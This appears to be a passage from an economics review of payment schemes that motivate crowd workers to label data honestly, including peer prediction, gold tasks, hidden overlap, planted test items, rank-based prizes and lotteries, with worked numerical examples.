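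2. The second worker earns the same bonus if her label matches the first worker's. She can see that he has every reason to work, so she does best to work too.
3. The third worker is in the same position with respect to the second, and so on down the chain.

Working is then the only outcome left after everyone rules out choices that can't be best. This is possible because the first worker's pay depends on the principal's own label.

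Ichihashi and colleagues again place the tasks along a line. They assume that a diligent worker is never wrong and that the principal already knows the answer at one end. They prove that, if effort costs everyone the same, the cheapest way to make work the only outcome is to pay each worker for agreeing with the neighbour closer to that end. When one worker's effort costs much more than another's, it can be cheaper to first ensure that the workers on both sides of him are diligent.

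Paying each worker for agreeing with both neighbours would cost less, but the idle equilibrium would return, since his pay would again depend on someone who might be idle. The running example shows how much more it costs to rule that equilibrium out. Because labels in the example can be wrong, the best chain compares each worker with the principal and with everyone before him, as Ichihashi and colleagues point out for noisy signals.

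| Worker in the chain | Labels that his must match | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| First | The principal's | 3.78 |
| Second | The principal's and one other | 2.89 |
| Third | The principal's and two others | 2.72 |
| Fourth | The principal's and three others | 2.68 |

The total is 12.07, about 13% more than the 10.72 she would pay if she paid all four workers only when all five labels were the same. She pays the extra because, under that rule, four workers who always wrote A would keep 4.09 each, compared with 1.68 for honest work.

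The chain relies on workers trusting one another's reasoning. The fourth worker has to be confident that the third works, which depends on the third's confidence in the second. If there is a 10% chance that the person before him is just writing A, the smallest sufficient bonus rises to 8.93.

Workers who can talk to one another can also break the chain. The first worker does his job and tells the others his answer, and they copy it. Ichihashi and colleagues suggest deducting a very small amount whenever a worker's report matches any colleague's. The first worker then loses a little if others copy him, so he has a reason to keep his answer to himself. Side payments defeat this, because a worker who copies him is sure to get the bonus of 5.56, whereas honest work leaves her 2.78, so she can pay him nearly 2.78 for his answer and still come out ahead.

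Hierarchical grading applies the same idea to a class. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in a tree. Trusted graders check the students at the top, and each layer serves as the standard for the one below. If the top layer has enough reason to work, honest grading is the only equilibrium.

Checking workers in a hierarchy takes far fewer trusted reports than checking each one separately. Suppose each worker labels 20 items and the largest bonus is 20. The principal can check six of the first worker's items, have the second worker label six of the first worker's items among her own, have the third label six of the second's, and so on. Six trusted reports are then enough for a chain of any length, whereas separate checks would take six per worker. Workers must not know which of their items are shared.

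Gao and colleagues note that the scheme also requires every student to know which layer they are in. Goel and Faltings object that it treats students unequally, because those in lower layers are checked against less accurate judges. In the running example, a worker whose judge is always right would match that judge 80% of the time, while an equally good worker one layer down would match their judge only 68% of the time. With the same bonus of 5.56, the first worker would earn 4.44 on average and the second 3.78.

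### Working out everyone's accuracy from a few

Goel and Faltings remove this inequality by paying each worker for his estimated accuracy instead of for matches. The principal measures a few workers' accuracy by giving them *gold tasks*, items whose correct labels she already knows. She then gives new workers some of the same ordinary items as these workers, and estimates the new workers' accuracy from how often their labels agree.

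With two equally likely labels, the calculation is short. Suppose that a worker has a known accuracy a, that a new worker has an unknown accuracy q, and that their errors are independent. They agree with probability

m = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q),

so

q = (m − 1 + a)/(2a − 1).

If a is 0.8 and they agree on 68% of the shared items, q is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. If the colleague is less accurate and a is 0.6, an honest worker agrees with him on only 56% of the items, but q is still 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. Even a colleague who reverses all his labels is useful, because the principal knows from the gold tasks that he is nearly always wrong. The principal can't use only those colleagues whose accuracy is 0.5 to judge others, because the formula then divides by zero.

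She pays each worker in proportion to 2q − 1, which is 0.6 for an honest worker, zero for a guesser and −0.6 for someone who reverses his signals. A price of 1.67 covers the effort, and it doesn't rise when gold tasks become rarer. Goel and Faltings prove that if a worker treats all his items alike, honest work is his best choice whatever the others do.

The proof assumes that the pairs share a very large number of items. With 30 shared items and a = 0.8, the estimate of a diligent worker's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and errors accumulate because the principal uses each estimate to make the next. If she estimates the first worker's accuracy at 0.75 when it is 0.8, she estimates the second's at 0.86. In a simulation, Goel and Faltings gave 30 gold tasks to five workers and used their answers to score rounds of 25, 125 and 625 more workers. Only about a third of the workers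 were honest, but they earned more on average than the others. Those who ignored the items averaged about zero, and those who reversed their labels lost money. In a small trial on Mechanical Turk, workers under the scheme spent longer on hard yes-or-no questions about language and answered them more accurately.

If every worker in the first round idles, the principal pays them nothing but has nobody to use as a standard and must keep assigning gold tasks.

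Copying does more damage, because it violates the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose workers can copy labels from a language model that is right 70% of the time. If two workers both copy, the gold tasks show that the first has an accuracy of 0.7, and the two agree on every task. The formula then gives the second an accuracy of 0.7/0.4, or 175%. Even if the principal caps this at 100%, the copier scores 1 and an honest worker 0.6. At a price just above 1.67, the first worker copies too, since copying earns him about 0.67 without effort and working leaves him almost nothing. Raising the price above 5 fixes this, because the first worker then prefers to work. The second worker gains nothing by copying once the two no longer make the same mistakes, and the scheme becomes another chain.

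### Golden questions for preference labels

When people compare chatbot answers, the principal may have no trusted report even for the items she wants to check, because careful people can prefer different answers. She can't judge a worker by the finished model either, since its training data come from many sources. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, suggest mixing in some comparisons that have a clear answer. The principal uses these to estimate how carefully the worker chooses, and adds a bonus to his basic wage if the estimate passes a test.

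The test is harder to design than an ordinary statistical test because the worker adjusts his effort to it. Suppose a worker from the running example answers 100 golden questions and must get 70 right to pass. If he examines every item, he passes about 99% of the time. If he examines nine items out of ten and guesses the rest, he still passes 96% of the time, so he has little reason to examine them all. Raising the pass mark to 77 lowers these pass rates to 81% and 56%. He then has a strong reason to examine every item, but he fails almost one time in five even when he does.

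A pass mark that motivates full effort therefore has to stay close to what a diligent worker achieves, however many questions the principal uses. Liu and colleagues prove that, with such a pass mark, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, whereas it would shrink exponentially if the worker's effort were fixed. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a little under 60%. The remaining variance matters because they assume workers dislike risk and so want higher pay to accept a bonus that depends partly on luck.

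Golden questions should have nearly certain answers and look like all the other items. Liu and colleagues find them with a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They select the comparisons where the model is most confident. On most of the six human preference datasets they tested, the model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time for the tenth of items where it was most confident. They suggest that experts then review the selection.

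An experiment with 90 people on Prolific compared golden questions chosen by a reward model with the attention checks common in surveys, such as an instruction to select the first option. People who answered all their golden questions correctly were more accurate on the ordinary items than people who missed at least one, and the gap was wider for the questions chosen by the reward model than for the attention checks. So the reward model's questions are better at telling careful workers from careless ones, but the result doesn't show that they made anyone more careful.

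A worker who pastes every comparison into a chatbot will probably do very well on questions chosen because a model finds them easy, even if the chatbot often disagrees with people on harder ones. Questions on which experts agree and chatbots are usually wrong would catch this worker, but finding them takes experts, and the list would need updating with each new model.

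## Keeping workers from knowing when they are compared or tested

Golden questions work only if the worker can't tell them apart from the other items. Similarly, hiding which items go to two workers can save the principal most of the expense of hiring two for every item, even if she knows none of the right answers.

### Hidden overlap

Suppose the principal assigns each item to one worker, except for a few randomly chosen items that she assigns to two. The workers don't know which items are shared. She pays a bonus for a label only if it matches a colleague's label for the same item, and she pays nothing for any other label.

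The arithmetic is the same as for spot checks by a source that is right 80% of the time. If a share q of each worker's labels overlaps with a colleague's, the bonus must be 5.56/q, or 55.56 at an overlap of 10%. Expected pay stays at 3.78 per label, but the principal saves money because she buys fewer labels. Each item that goes to two workers produces two overlapping labels, so an overlap of 10% requires duplicating only one item in 19.

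| Share of labels that overlap | Bonus for a match | Chance that a diligent worker's label earns it | Expected pay per label | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.56 | 68% | 3.78 | 7.56 |
| 50% | 11.11 | 34% | 3.78 | 5.04 |
| 25% | 22.22 | 17% | 3.78 | 4.32 |
| 10% | 55.56 | 6.8% | 3.78 | 3.98 |
| 1% | 555.56 | 0.7% | 3.78 | 3.80 |

Her labels are no less accurate than before. But hidden overlap doesn't protect her from workers who all write A, because they still keep twice as much as honest workers at any rate of overlap.

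Capping the bonus limits the saving. With a cap of 20, the lowest possible overlap is 28%, the same as for spot checks, and each item costs her 4.39. Rare comparisons also make her wage bill unpredictable. If she buys 1,000 labels and sends five items to two workers each, she owes 1,111 for each pair that matches. Her total bill averages 3,778 but can range from 0 to 5,556.

Workers face more risk when fewer labels overlap. Someone who carefully labels 20 items earns nothing 24% of the time if 10% of labels overlap, and 87% of the time if 1% do. Suppose a worker values each payment at its square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much to him. Halving the overlap then requires quadrupling the bonus to keep his incentive the same, which doubles his expected pay. At 10% overlap, he costs ten times as much per label as at full overlap. Azrieli leaves out contracts that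 pay only when rare, secret monitoring takes place, partly because they are so sensitive to workers' attitudes to risk.

### Whether workers can trust the principal to pay

Hidden overlap also requires the workers to trust the principal. She owes money only when she compares two labels and they match, and the workers can't see whether this has happened. She could hide the matches, or never compare any labels, and pay nothing.

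Bohren and Kravitz show that the best rate of overlap depends on this trust. If the firm can commit to disclosing every comparison, it should compare workers as rarely as it can. In their moderation example, where looking at an image costs a worker 0.02 and reveals the truth, the site pays 0.40/q for a match on "objectionable" and 0.021/q for a match on "acceptable". (The paper prints the second figure as 0.21/q, a misplaced decimal point.) The expected wage is 0.04 per image for any q.

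The site can lower the expected wage further, to almost exactly 0.02 per image, by giving each worker a job of ten images and paying him only if it has compared all ten and all ten match. But at an overlap of 10%, the site compares all ten images in only one job out of ten billion, and it must pay about 3.3 million for ten matching verdicts of "acceptable". The theory assumes that the firm has unlimited funds and that workers don't mind such odds.

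Bohren and Kravitz then suppose that the firm can hide a colleague's report but can't invent one. Workers no longer believe a promise to pay more for labels that the firm has compared, since it could claim that it hadn't compared them. The best credible contract pays a wage unless the firm produces a report that contradicts the worker's. Similarly, buyers on Mechanical Turk pay a flat wage unless they reject the work.

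In the running example the wage is still 5.56/q, because effort reduces the chance of losing it by 0.18q. But the worker now also gets the wage for labels that nobody compared, so at an overlap of 10% he averages 53.78 per label instead of 3.78. The principal's cost per item is lowest when every label overlaps, and it is then 7.56 again. If she pays label by label and workers don't trust her to disclose matches, she saves nothing by keeping comparisons secret. For the moderation site, Bohren and Kravitz put the cost at about 0.10 per image, although by their formula sending every image to two workers would cost only 0.08.

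Larger jobs restore much of the saving, because a worker can lose his wage for the whole job over a single contradiction. Suppose there are two equally likely labels, effort costs 1, and a worker who looks at an item learns the truth. A worker who guesses on all J items in a job escapes contradiction with probability (1 − q/2)^J. In this case, Bohren and Kravitz's formulas give a wage of J + 1 for the whole job and the following costs.

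| Items in a job | Best share of labels to overlap | Wage for the job | Cost per item | Cost per item if workers trust the firm to disclose matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 60% | 6 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 43% | 11 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 9% | 101 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

These figures hold only if diligent workers never contradict each other. With the running example's accuracy of 0.8, a diligent worker would keep his wage for a job of ten only 23% of the time. Bohren and Kravitz suggest that a firm with noisy workers tolerate a few mismatches, make the jobs smaller or compare workers less often.

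If the firm could fine workers, it wouldn't need their trust. At an overlap of 10%, for example, the moderation site could pay 0.02 per image and charge 3.98 for a mismatch. It would then gain by disclosing mismatches, and it couldn't collect a fine without showing the other report.

Bohren and Kravitz also compare overlap with slipping in items whose answers the firm already knows. If two workers label 20 items each and six of each worker's items are known, the firm gets 28 new labels. If the workers instead share six items, it gets 34 for the same wages. But known items can remove the equilibrium in which nobody works, so they suggest combining the two methods.

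### Tests whose answer the principal created

A principal can also know the right answer because she secretly created the situation being checked. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) uses this idea to motivate someone whose only job is to check on others. In the 2010 version, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she paid him for reporting a mismatch, he would report one without counting, and a fixed wage would give him no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money out of the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none.

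The full contract covers Friday, a worker, and Robinson, his monitor. Effort costs each of them 1. If Robinson monitors, he sees whether Friday worked, and if he rests, he learns nothing. The principal instructs each of them privately. With probability μ she tells Friday to work, and otherwise she tells him to shirk. With probability σ she tells Robinson to monitor, and otherwise she tells him to rest.

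| Secret instructions | Robinson reports "worked" | Robinson reports "shirked" |
|---|---|---|
| Friday works, Robinson monitors | Robinson gets 1/μ, Friday gets 1/σ | Nothing |
| Friday shirks, Robinson monitors | Nothing | Robinson gets 1/(1 − μ) |
| Robinson rests | Nothing | Nothing |

Take μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.2, so the three payments are 1.11, 5 and 10. When Robinson has orders to monitor, doing so earns him 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting 1 for his effort. If he rests and reports "worked", he gets 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 on average, and if he rests and reports "shirked", he gets 0.1 × 10 = 1. Friday knows that Robinson monitors a fifth of the time, so working earns him 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average, which just covers his effort. Slightly larger payments make both strictly prefer to obey.

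The principal would like Friday to work all the time and Robinson to rest all the time, since monitoring produces nothing by itself. She can get as close to this as she likes, but the payments grow without limit as she does. If she can't pay more than 20, Friday has to shirk at least 5% of the time and Robinson has to monitor at least 5% of the time. She can't have Friday work every time, because Robinson could then correctly report that Friday worked without checking.

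Rahman proves a general condition for contracts like this. The principal can enforce a pattern of behaviour, however much effort it takes to follow, exactly when every way of disobeying would change the probabilities of the reports under at least one set of instructions in the pattern. Different sets of instructions can expose different kinds of disobedience. Suppose Bob is told to choose an action that produces a good signal half the time if Ann does one thing and a third of the time if she does another. He could match either rate by randomizing between two easier actions, one that always gives a good signal and one that never does. But if he doesn't know what Ann is doing, he can't match both.

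A weaker condition is enough if the principal is satisfied with coming arbitrarily close to the pattern. Disobeying the pattern must be detectable through some behaviour, which may be rare and outside the pattern, such as Robinson's monitoring. The monitor may still have undetectable ways to cheat, but these produce the same reports as real monitoring in every situation, so they catch a shirking Friday just as well. The buyer of labels can't be as relaxed about shortcuts, because she wants the information itself.

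In labelling, a reviewer could take Robinson's place and say whether each of a first worker's labels is right. The principal could secretly reverse 10% of the labels before the reviewer sees them, then pay him 27.78 for calling a reversed label wrong and 3.09 for calling an untouched one right. In the running example, a diligent reviewer would earn 3.78 on average and an idle one 2.78, the same as under a bonus for agreement. The principal gains nothing from the reversals because she knows which labels she reversed but not which were right. The first worker was wrong on about 20% of the items, and reversing those labels makes them right. If the first worker guessed, the reviewer has no reason to work.

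The principal does better if she can change the item. Airport security in the United States tests staff this way, by showing images of bombs on their X-ray screens. On the moderation site, suppose the principal pastes forbidden content into 10% of the images. She pays a moderator 17.54 for flagging one of these and 1.95 for accepting an untouched image. If he is right 80% of the time, he earns 2.75 on average by working, while someone who always writes "objectionable", or always "acceptable", earns 1.75. Comparing two moderators' labels cost 11.36 per moderator. This method needs only one moderator, and since his pay doesn't depend on his colleagues, the equilibrium in which moderators make no effort disappears.

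Planted errors motivate people to find the kind of error that the principal can plant. She can easily add spelling mistakes to an essay, but weakening its argument convincingly is much harder, so graders might read for spelling. Bohren and Kravitz recount that the rock band Van Halen's long contract with concert venues required a bowl of M&M's with no brown ones. If the singer found a brown one, he knew the organisers might also have missed the technical requirements, but organisers who had read only the catering pages would have passed this test.

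Azrieli points out that instead of using Rahman's contract, the principal can hire two monitors and pay them only if their reports match. She still has to tell the worker to shirk now and then to keep the monitors uncertain, but the monitors' pay no longer depends on her secret instructions.

### Secret assignments

Spreading workers over different tasks conflicts with keeping their tasks similar enough to compare cheaply. Ichihashi and colleagues (2024) show that this conflict nearly disappears if the employer assigns the tasks at random and in secret.

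In the simplest case, one worker can learn the answer for certain by making an effort that costs him 1. The principal knows the answer to a familiar task but wants him to investigate a distant one. With a small probability p she gives him the familiar task instead, and he can't tell which he has. She pays him 2/p if he has the familiar task and gets it right, and nothing otherwise. If he makes the effort, his expected pay is 2, the same as if she could check his answer to the distant task and paid him 2 for getting it right. Because p is small, she almost always gets the answer to the distant task.

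With several workers, each knows his own task but not his colleagues'. Suppose there are four and p is 0.1.

1. In 90% of cases the four workers get four different tasks, spread as widely as the principal likes, and she pays nobody.
2. In the other 10%, one worker secretly duplicates a colleague's task. The colleague gets a bonus of 80 if their reports match. Each worker has a 2.5% chance of being the one whose task a colleague duplicates, so he expects 0.025 × 80 = 2 if he works and 1 if he guesses.
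3. The worker who moved to a colleague's task earns a separate bonus for agreeing with the next report along the line towards the principal's own expertise, as in the chain contract.

If the bonuses are slightly larger, working is then the only outcome that rational workers can reach. Anyone who duplicates the first worker's task will have her report compared with what the principal already knows, so she works. The first worker can't rule out that a colleague is duplicating his task, so he works too. The principal can then use his report to check whoever duplicates the second worker's task, and so on.

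Suppose the tasks are so far apart that neighbouring ones have the same answer 68% of the time. An open chain of comparisons would cost 15.11 in total, or 3.78 per worker. Secret assignment costs less than 9 in total at p = 0.1 and approaches 8 as p shrinks. In the 2026 version of the paper, Ichihashi and colleagues explain that the saving arises because the principal can choose which comparisons workers think possible separately from the tasks she usually gives them. The 2024 version adds that the principal's funds and the workers' attitudes to risk limit the benefit, as they do with hidden overlap.

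### Workers who recognise tests or compare notes

A worker who can recognise the overlapping items needs to work only on those. At 10% overlap, doing so nets him 3.68 per label, compared with 2.78 for honest work, and only 53% of his labels are right.

Even a rough clue about which items are duplicated is a problem. Suppose 10% of labels overlap on average, but only 2% of those on long essays, because the principal duplicates mostly short ones. A bonus of 55.56 no longer motivates anyone to read the long essays, which would take a bonus of 278. The principal therefore has to duplicate every kind of item that workers can tell apart at the same rate. Planted errors are easier to spot than duplicates, since pasting something into an image may leave traces, and workers may see the same test twice. On the moderation site, a worker who can recognise the planted images flags them, writes "acceptable"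 on everything else, and keeps 3.51 per image without examining any, while a diligent moderator keeps 1.75.

Workers can also find out about tests from each other. Robinson and Friday both gain if Friday reveals his instruction, because Robinson can then report it without monitoring, and Friday can collect his pay without working. Rahman notes that keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, and gives different payments under which Friday does at least as well by lying to Robinson. But no payments of this kind can stop Robinson from buying the information.

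When overlap is hidden, workers can earn more by finding out who else has their items. At an overlap of 10%, two honest workers with the same item each net 36.78 from it on average. If they discover that they share it, they can write the same label without looking at the item and net 55.56 each, a gain of 18.78. At an overlap of 1%, the gain is 178.78, so rarer comparisons make each discovery worth more, although partners are harder to find. Workers could find partners quickly by posting the items they have received on a forum.

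Under secret assignment, the worker who moves to a colleague's task can tell from the task that she is there to check someone. If she always warned her colleague, workers who heard no warning could conclude that nobody was checking them and stop working. Ichihashi and colleagues suggest secret assignment for settings where people have little chance to talk, such as anonymous reviewers, outside consultants, or research assistants who don't know each other. They also mention Mechanical Turk, where buyers don't have to reveal how many workers have the same task, although many workers there communicate.

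## Turning scores into wages

The rules that correct for chance agreement give workers points, which the principal has to convert into money. In the running example, two diligent workers average 0.18 points per label under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Paying 5.56 per point therefore gives each of them an average of 1 per label, which covers the cost of the effort. But 16% of each worker's labels score −1, and he would owe the principal 5.56 for each of these. Limited liability prevents her from collecting this, so she has to add 5.56 to every payment.

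| Rule | Possible payments | Average pay of two diligent workers | What they keep after effort | What two workers who always write A keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0 or 5.56 | 3.78 | 2.78 | 5.56 |
| Agreement minus chance agreement, with fines | −5.56, 0 or 5.56 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, without fines | 0, 5.56 or 11.11 | 6.56 | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Without fines, the idle pair keeps as much as the diligent pair at a price of 5.56 per point, so the price has to be slightly higher. At a price of 6, diligent workers keep 6.08 and idle ones 6. A larger margin is expensive because the constant rises with the price. To put diligent workers ahead by 1 per label, the principal has to pay 11.11 per point, which raises her average payment to 13.11.

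Even then, workers can earn more per hour by making no effort. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, point out that online workers can earn more by spending less time on each task and completing more of them. Someone who writes A on everything could collect the constant hundreds of times an hour, so the principal also has to limit how many labels each worker can submit.

### Paying for a batch

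The constant is large because it has to cover the worst possible score, however unlikely. In Zhang and Schoenebeck's example, a worker averages 10 points with full effort and 9.9 with 90% effort, but could score 0 either way. Full effort costs the worker $10 and the reduced effort $9, so the principal has to pay $10 per point to make the last tenth of the effort worthwhile. With fines, she could subtract 9 from every score and pay $10 on average. (The paper subtracts 9.9, which would leave the worker only $1.) Without fines, she pays $100 on average, ten times the cost of the work.

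The principal can save most of this money by scoring many labels together and paying nothing when the average score is negative. Suppose a worker in the running example labels 100 items, and the principal averages 50 independent scores from them. A diligent worker's average is then below zero only about 3% of the time. If she pays in proportion to the average when it is positive, she can motivate the work for about 1.28 per label instead of 6.56.

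The remaining 0.28 above the cost of effort is what a coin-tosser would earn from lucky scores. With only 20 labels in the batch, luck matters more, and the expected pay is about 1.8 per label. Zhang and Schoenebeck measure this with a rule's *sensitivity*, which is the rate at which a worker's average score rises with his effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. A more sensitive rule lets the principal pay less for the same effort.

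### Paying by rank

Zhang and Schoenebeck propose paying workers according to their rank. Suppose 50 workers each label 100 items, and the principal gives a prize of about 216 to each of the 25 with the highest average scores. If the others are diligent, a diligent worker wins half the time and a guesser wins about 4% of the time. The average pay is 1.08 per label. A worker who skips a tenth of his items saves 10 in effort and loses about 16 in expected prize money.

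Zhang and Schoenebeck describe a contest in which a single prize of $80 would get ten workers to put in $10 worth of effort each. Nobody would enter, because each worker would expect to win only $8. Raising the prize would also change how hard they work, so the principal has to divide the money among more winners. For risk-neutral workers, a single prize is cheapest if each worker's expected winnings at least cover the cost of their effort. Otherwise, equal prizes for a top group are enough. If workers dislike losses or risk, the best scheme typically rewards more of them.

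A fixed prize fund pays out even when nobody makes an effort, which Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule was designed to prevent. If all 50 workers toss coins, the top half still win prizes, so each worker earns 108 on average, while diligent workers keep about 8 after accounting for their effort. Nobody gains by being the only one to work. The principal can solve this by withholding the prizes when the group's average score is close to zero.

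A contest can also reward misreporting that lowers a worker's average score but makes it more variable. Suppose 50 workers on the moderation site each label 100 images under the peer truth serum, which pays more for a match on a rarer label. A worker who always writes "objectionable" averages zero points, while honest workers average about 0.1. But his score varies much more than theirs, because a few lucky matches on the rare label earn many points. If there is only one prize, he wins it roughly 3.5% of the time, compared with 2% for an honest worker. If the top half win prizes, he wins one only about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for an honest worker.

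Zhang and Schoenebeck's remedy is to add the same kind of random noise to everybody's score. This makes the cheater's extra variability matter less, while his lower average still counts against him. They prove that enough noise makes honesty the best strategy in a one-prize contest if scores follow a bell curve. In their simulations, noise with five times the standard deviation of the original scores was often enough. In the moderation example, that much noise would bring the cheater's chance of winning below 2%. It would also cut the scores' sensitivity to about a fifth of its original level, so the principal may have to pay more for the same effort.

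The simulations used answer patterns from two sets of real labels, one on whether chemical compounds could be synthesised and the other on the sentiment of tweets. Each of 52 simulated workers labelled 100 items and could choose any effort e between 0 and 1 at a cost of e². With most of the scoring rules, paying by rank cost the principal little more than the workers' total cost of effort over a wide range of target efforts, even after she added the noise. Payments proportional to the score were much higher, and for one rule whose scores had no lower limit, they were hundreds or thousands of times the cost of effort.

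These results describe workers who are all alike and who expect the others to be diligent and honest. Zhang and Schoenebeck also tested only one family of misreports, in which a worker sometimes replaces one label with another, so deterring other kinds of cheating might require more noise.

### Workers who care about more than the average

The guarantees for chance-corrected scores are about averages, and they apply to a worker's wellbeing only if he values every point equally, which many people don't. A student who grades essays for credit may care only about her letter grade, and most people would rather have 5.56 points for certain than an even chance of 0 or 11.11.

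Suppose the workers in the running example value each payment at its square root, and the principal pays 0, 5.56 or 11.11 for a label. If both workers always write A, each gets 5.56 for certain, which they value at 2.36. If both are honest, each has a 50% chance of 5.56 and a 34% chance of 11.11, which they value at only 2.31 on average. They would therefore prefer to both write A even if looking at the items took no effort.

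*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* gives examples in which a worker gains by misreporting even though his colleague is honest. In the first, both workers label the same two items, and the principal uses one item for the reward and the other for the deduction, then swaps them. In the running example, an honest worker then gets the lowest possible score 5% of the time, while one who always writes A never does. Always writing A therefore protects a worker from dismissal if the principal dismisses those with the lowest score. Another example uses the peer truth serum, which pays most for a match on the rarest label. On the moderation site, an honest worker gets this highest payment for 7% of images, while a worker who always writes "objectionable" gets it for 23%.

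The paper requires a stronger property from the theory of choice under risk. One distribution of scores *stochastically dominates* another if, for every possible mark, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that mark. If the scores from honest reporting stochastically dominate those from every kind of misreporting, then everyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one does best to be honest, whatever their attitude to risk, grades or thresholds.

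A lottery can provide the property for any honest scoring rule whose scores have an upper and a lower limit. The principal turns each score into a chance of winning a single prize. In the running example, scores of −1, 0 and 1 become chances of 0%, 50% and 100% of winning 11.11. Two honest workers each win 59% of the time, and two workers who always write A each win 50% of the time. Since there is only one prize, a worker can do better only by raising the chance of winning it. Miller and colleagues had already suggested such lotteries for risk-averse raters.

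The lottery keeps honest reporting in the worker's interest, but he will work only if the prize is large enough. Working raises his chance of winning by 9 percentage points. A risk-neutral worker needs a prize of 11.11, and his average pay is 6.56, as before. A worker who values money at its square root needs a prize of about 123, and his average pay is about 73.

A single lottery for a whole batch also wastes most of the batch's information. A diligent worker would win nothing 41% of the time, however many items he had labelled. The paper therefore splits the batch into small groups of items, holds a separate lottery for each group and adds up the winnings. The groups must not overlap, because using an item twice would bring back the problem in the two-item example.

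For tasks with two labels, the paper also proposes a rule that needs no lottery, *enforced agreement*.

1. The principal decides in advance how many times each label should appear in a worker's batch.
2. If the worker has used one label too often, she changes randomly chosen reports of that label to the other one.
3. She then pays a flat bonus for each report that matches a colleague's.

On the moderation site, the principal might require 23 "objectionable" labels in every 100. A worker who always writes "acceptable" would normally match a diligent colleague on 77% of images. After the principal changes 23 of every 100 of his labels at random to meet the requirement, he matches on about 65%, while an honest worker matches on about 68%. The paper proves that the scores from honest reporting then stochastically dominate those from any other strategy, whatever label counts the principal requires,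 as long as a worker's seeing a label makes it more likely that a colleague saw it too.

In the running example, suppose the principal requires 50 As and 50 Bs. She has to change about four of an honest worker's 100 labels on average, so he matches on 66.6% of items instead of 68%. A bonus of 6.04 per match is enough, and his average pay is 4.02 per label. This is much closer to plain agreement's 3.78 than to 6.56, because no payment can be negative, so the principal doesn't have to add a constant. Two workers who always write A match on half the items after the principal's changes and keep 3.02 each per label. Honest workers keep the same amount after the cost of their effort, so a slightly higher bonus makes honest work pay best.

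The calculation assumes that the worker decides beforehand how carefully to label the whole batch. If he keeps count, he may stop examining items before the end. Suppose he has labelled 99 of 100 items and written A on 52 of them. Writing B on the last item without looking gives him the same expected number of matches as examining it, because a B means that one fewer of his honest As is randomly changed. The principal can make this harder by not telling workers how many items they will get.

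Enforced agreement doesn't work as well with three or more labels. With three, it keeps the full guarantee only if each label is equally likely to appear by mistake whichever of the other two is the colleague's signal. In simulations based on real labels, enforcing equal numbers of both labels gave the most sensitive scores among the stochastically dominant rules in most two-label settings. For tasks with more labels, the peer truth serum with a lottery for each item was the most sensitive.

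The property also doesn't hold in contests, as the paper notes. A worker's chance of ranking above his colleagues depends on how his score moves with theirs, and a misreport can change this relationship even if it makes his own score worse.

### How well a score reflects the work

Two payment rules can offer the same incentive on average and still treat workers very differently. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) studies how much a worker's payment reveals about the quality of his reports. It gives the example of students who grade one another, for whom an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F "is not the same as a B". A lottery for a whole batch does very poorly by this standard, because a careful grader would fail 41% of the time.

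Xu and colleagues showed that measurement integrity and sensitivity correspond one to one, so the scores that best reflect quality are also the cheapest way to motivate effort in contests. They express both as a share of items checked against the truth, a measure called spot-check equivalence. The table applies this measure to a worker who labels 100 items in the running example while his colleagues are diligent and honest.

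| Score | Sensitivity | Equivalent share of items checked |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct labels, if the truth is known | 7.50 | 100% |
| Average agreement with four colleagues | 5.76 | 59% |
| Agreement with one colleague | 3.86 | 26% |
| Agreement minus chance agreement, using each item once | 1.86 | 6% |
| The same, with a lottery for every pair of items | 1.29 | 3% |
| Determinant rule, simple version | 1.15 | 2% |
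| One lottery for the whole batch | 0.18 | under 0.1% |

Having more colleagues per item helps a great deal because their mistakes partly cancel out. The chance-corrected score does badly here because it uses half of the comparisons to calculate the deduction. If the principal uses every item in every possible pairing, the chance-corrected score becomes almost as sensitive as plain agreement but loses the stochastic guarantee. The measure also assumes that colleagues are honest. It ranks plain agreement above the chance-corrected score, even though under plain agreement two workers who always write A earn twice as much as honest workers after subtracting the cost of effort.

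### When the principal doesn't know what effort costs

So far the principal has known that a label costs the worker 1. Usually she doesn't know the cost, which may differ between workers and items. *Learning to Incentivize* studies plain agreement when each worker draws a private cost for each item. A worker then examines an item if his cost is below a cut-off, and otherwise reports his first impression.

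The cut-off equals the extra pay he expects from looking carefully, which is the bonus times the gain in his accuracy times 2a − 1, where a is the average accuracy of his colleague's labels. The colleague also uses a cut-off, so a depends on the bonus. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, a first impression is right 60% of the time, and a careful look is right 80% of the time.

| Bonus | Highest cost at which workers look | Share of items they examine | Average accuracy | Average pay per label |
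|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.25 | 13% | 63% | 2.66 |
| 10.00 | 0.67 | 33% | 67% | 5.56 |
| 15.00 | 1.50 | 75% | 75% | 9.38 |
| 16.67 | 2.00 | 100% | 80% | 11.33 |

Each increase in the bonus has a larger effect than the last, because more careful colleagues are also better checks on each other. A principal who knows how costs are distributed can draw up such a table and pick the row that best balances accuracy against pay. The paper also shows that comparing each worker with the majority of a large enough group, instead of with one colleague, gets the same effort for less money.

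A principal who doesn't know the distribution of workers' costs can learn it from experience. In the first version of the scheme, she asks workers to report their costs along with their labels. Those who report high costs lose the chance of a larger bonus, which deters exaggeration. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) stops asking for costs and replaces plain agreement with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

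1. The principal divides the workers at random into two groups and compares each worker only with members of his own group.
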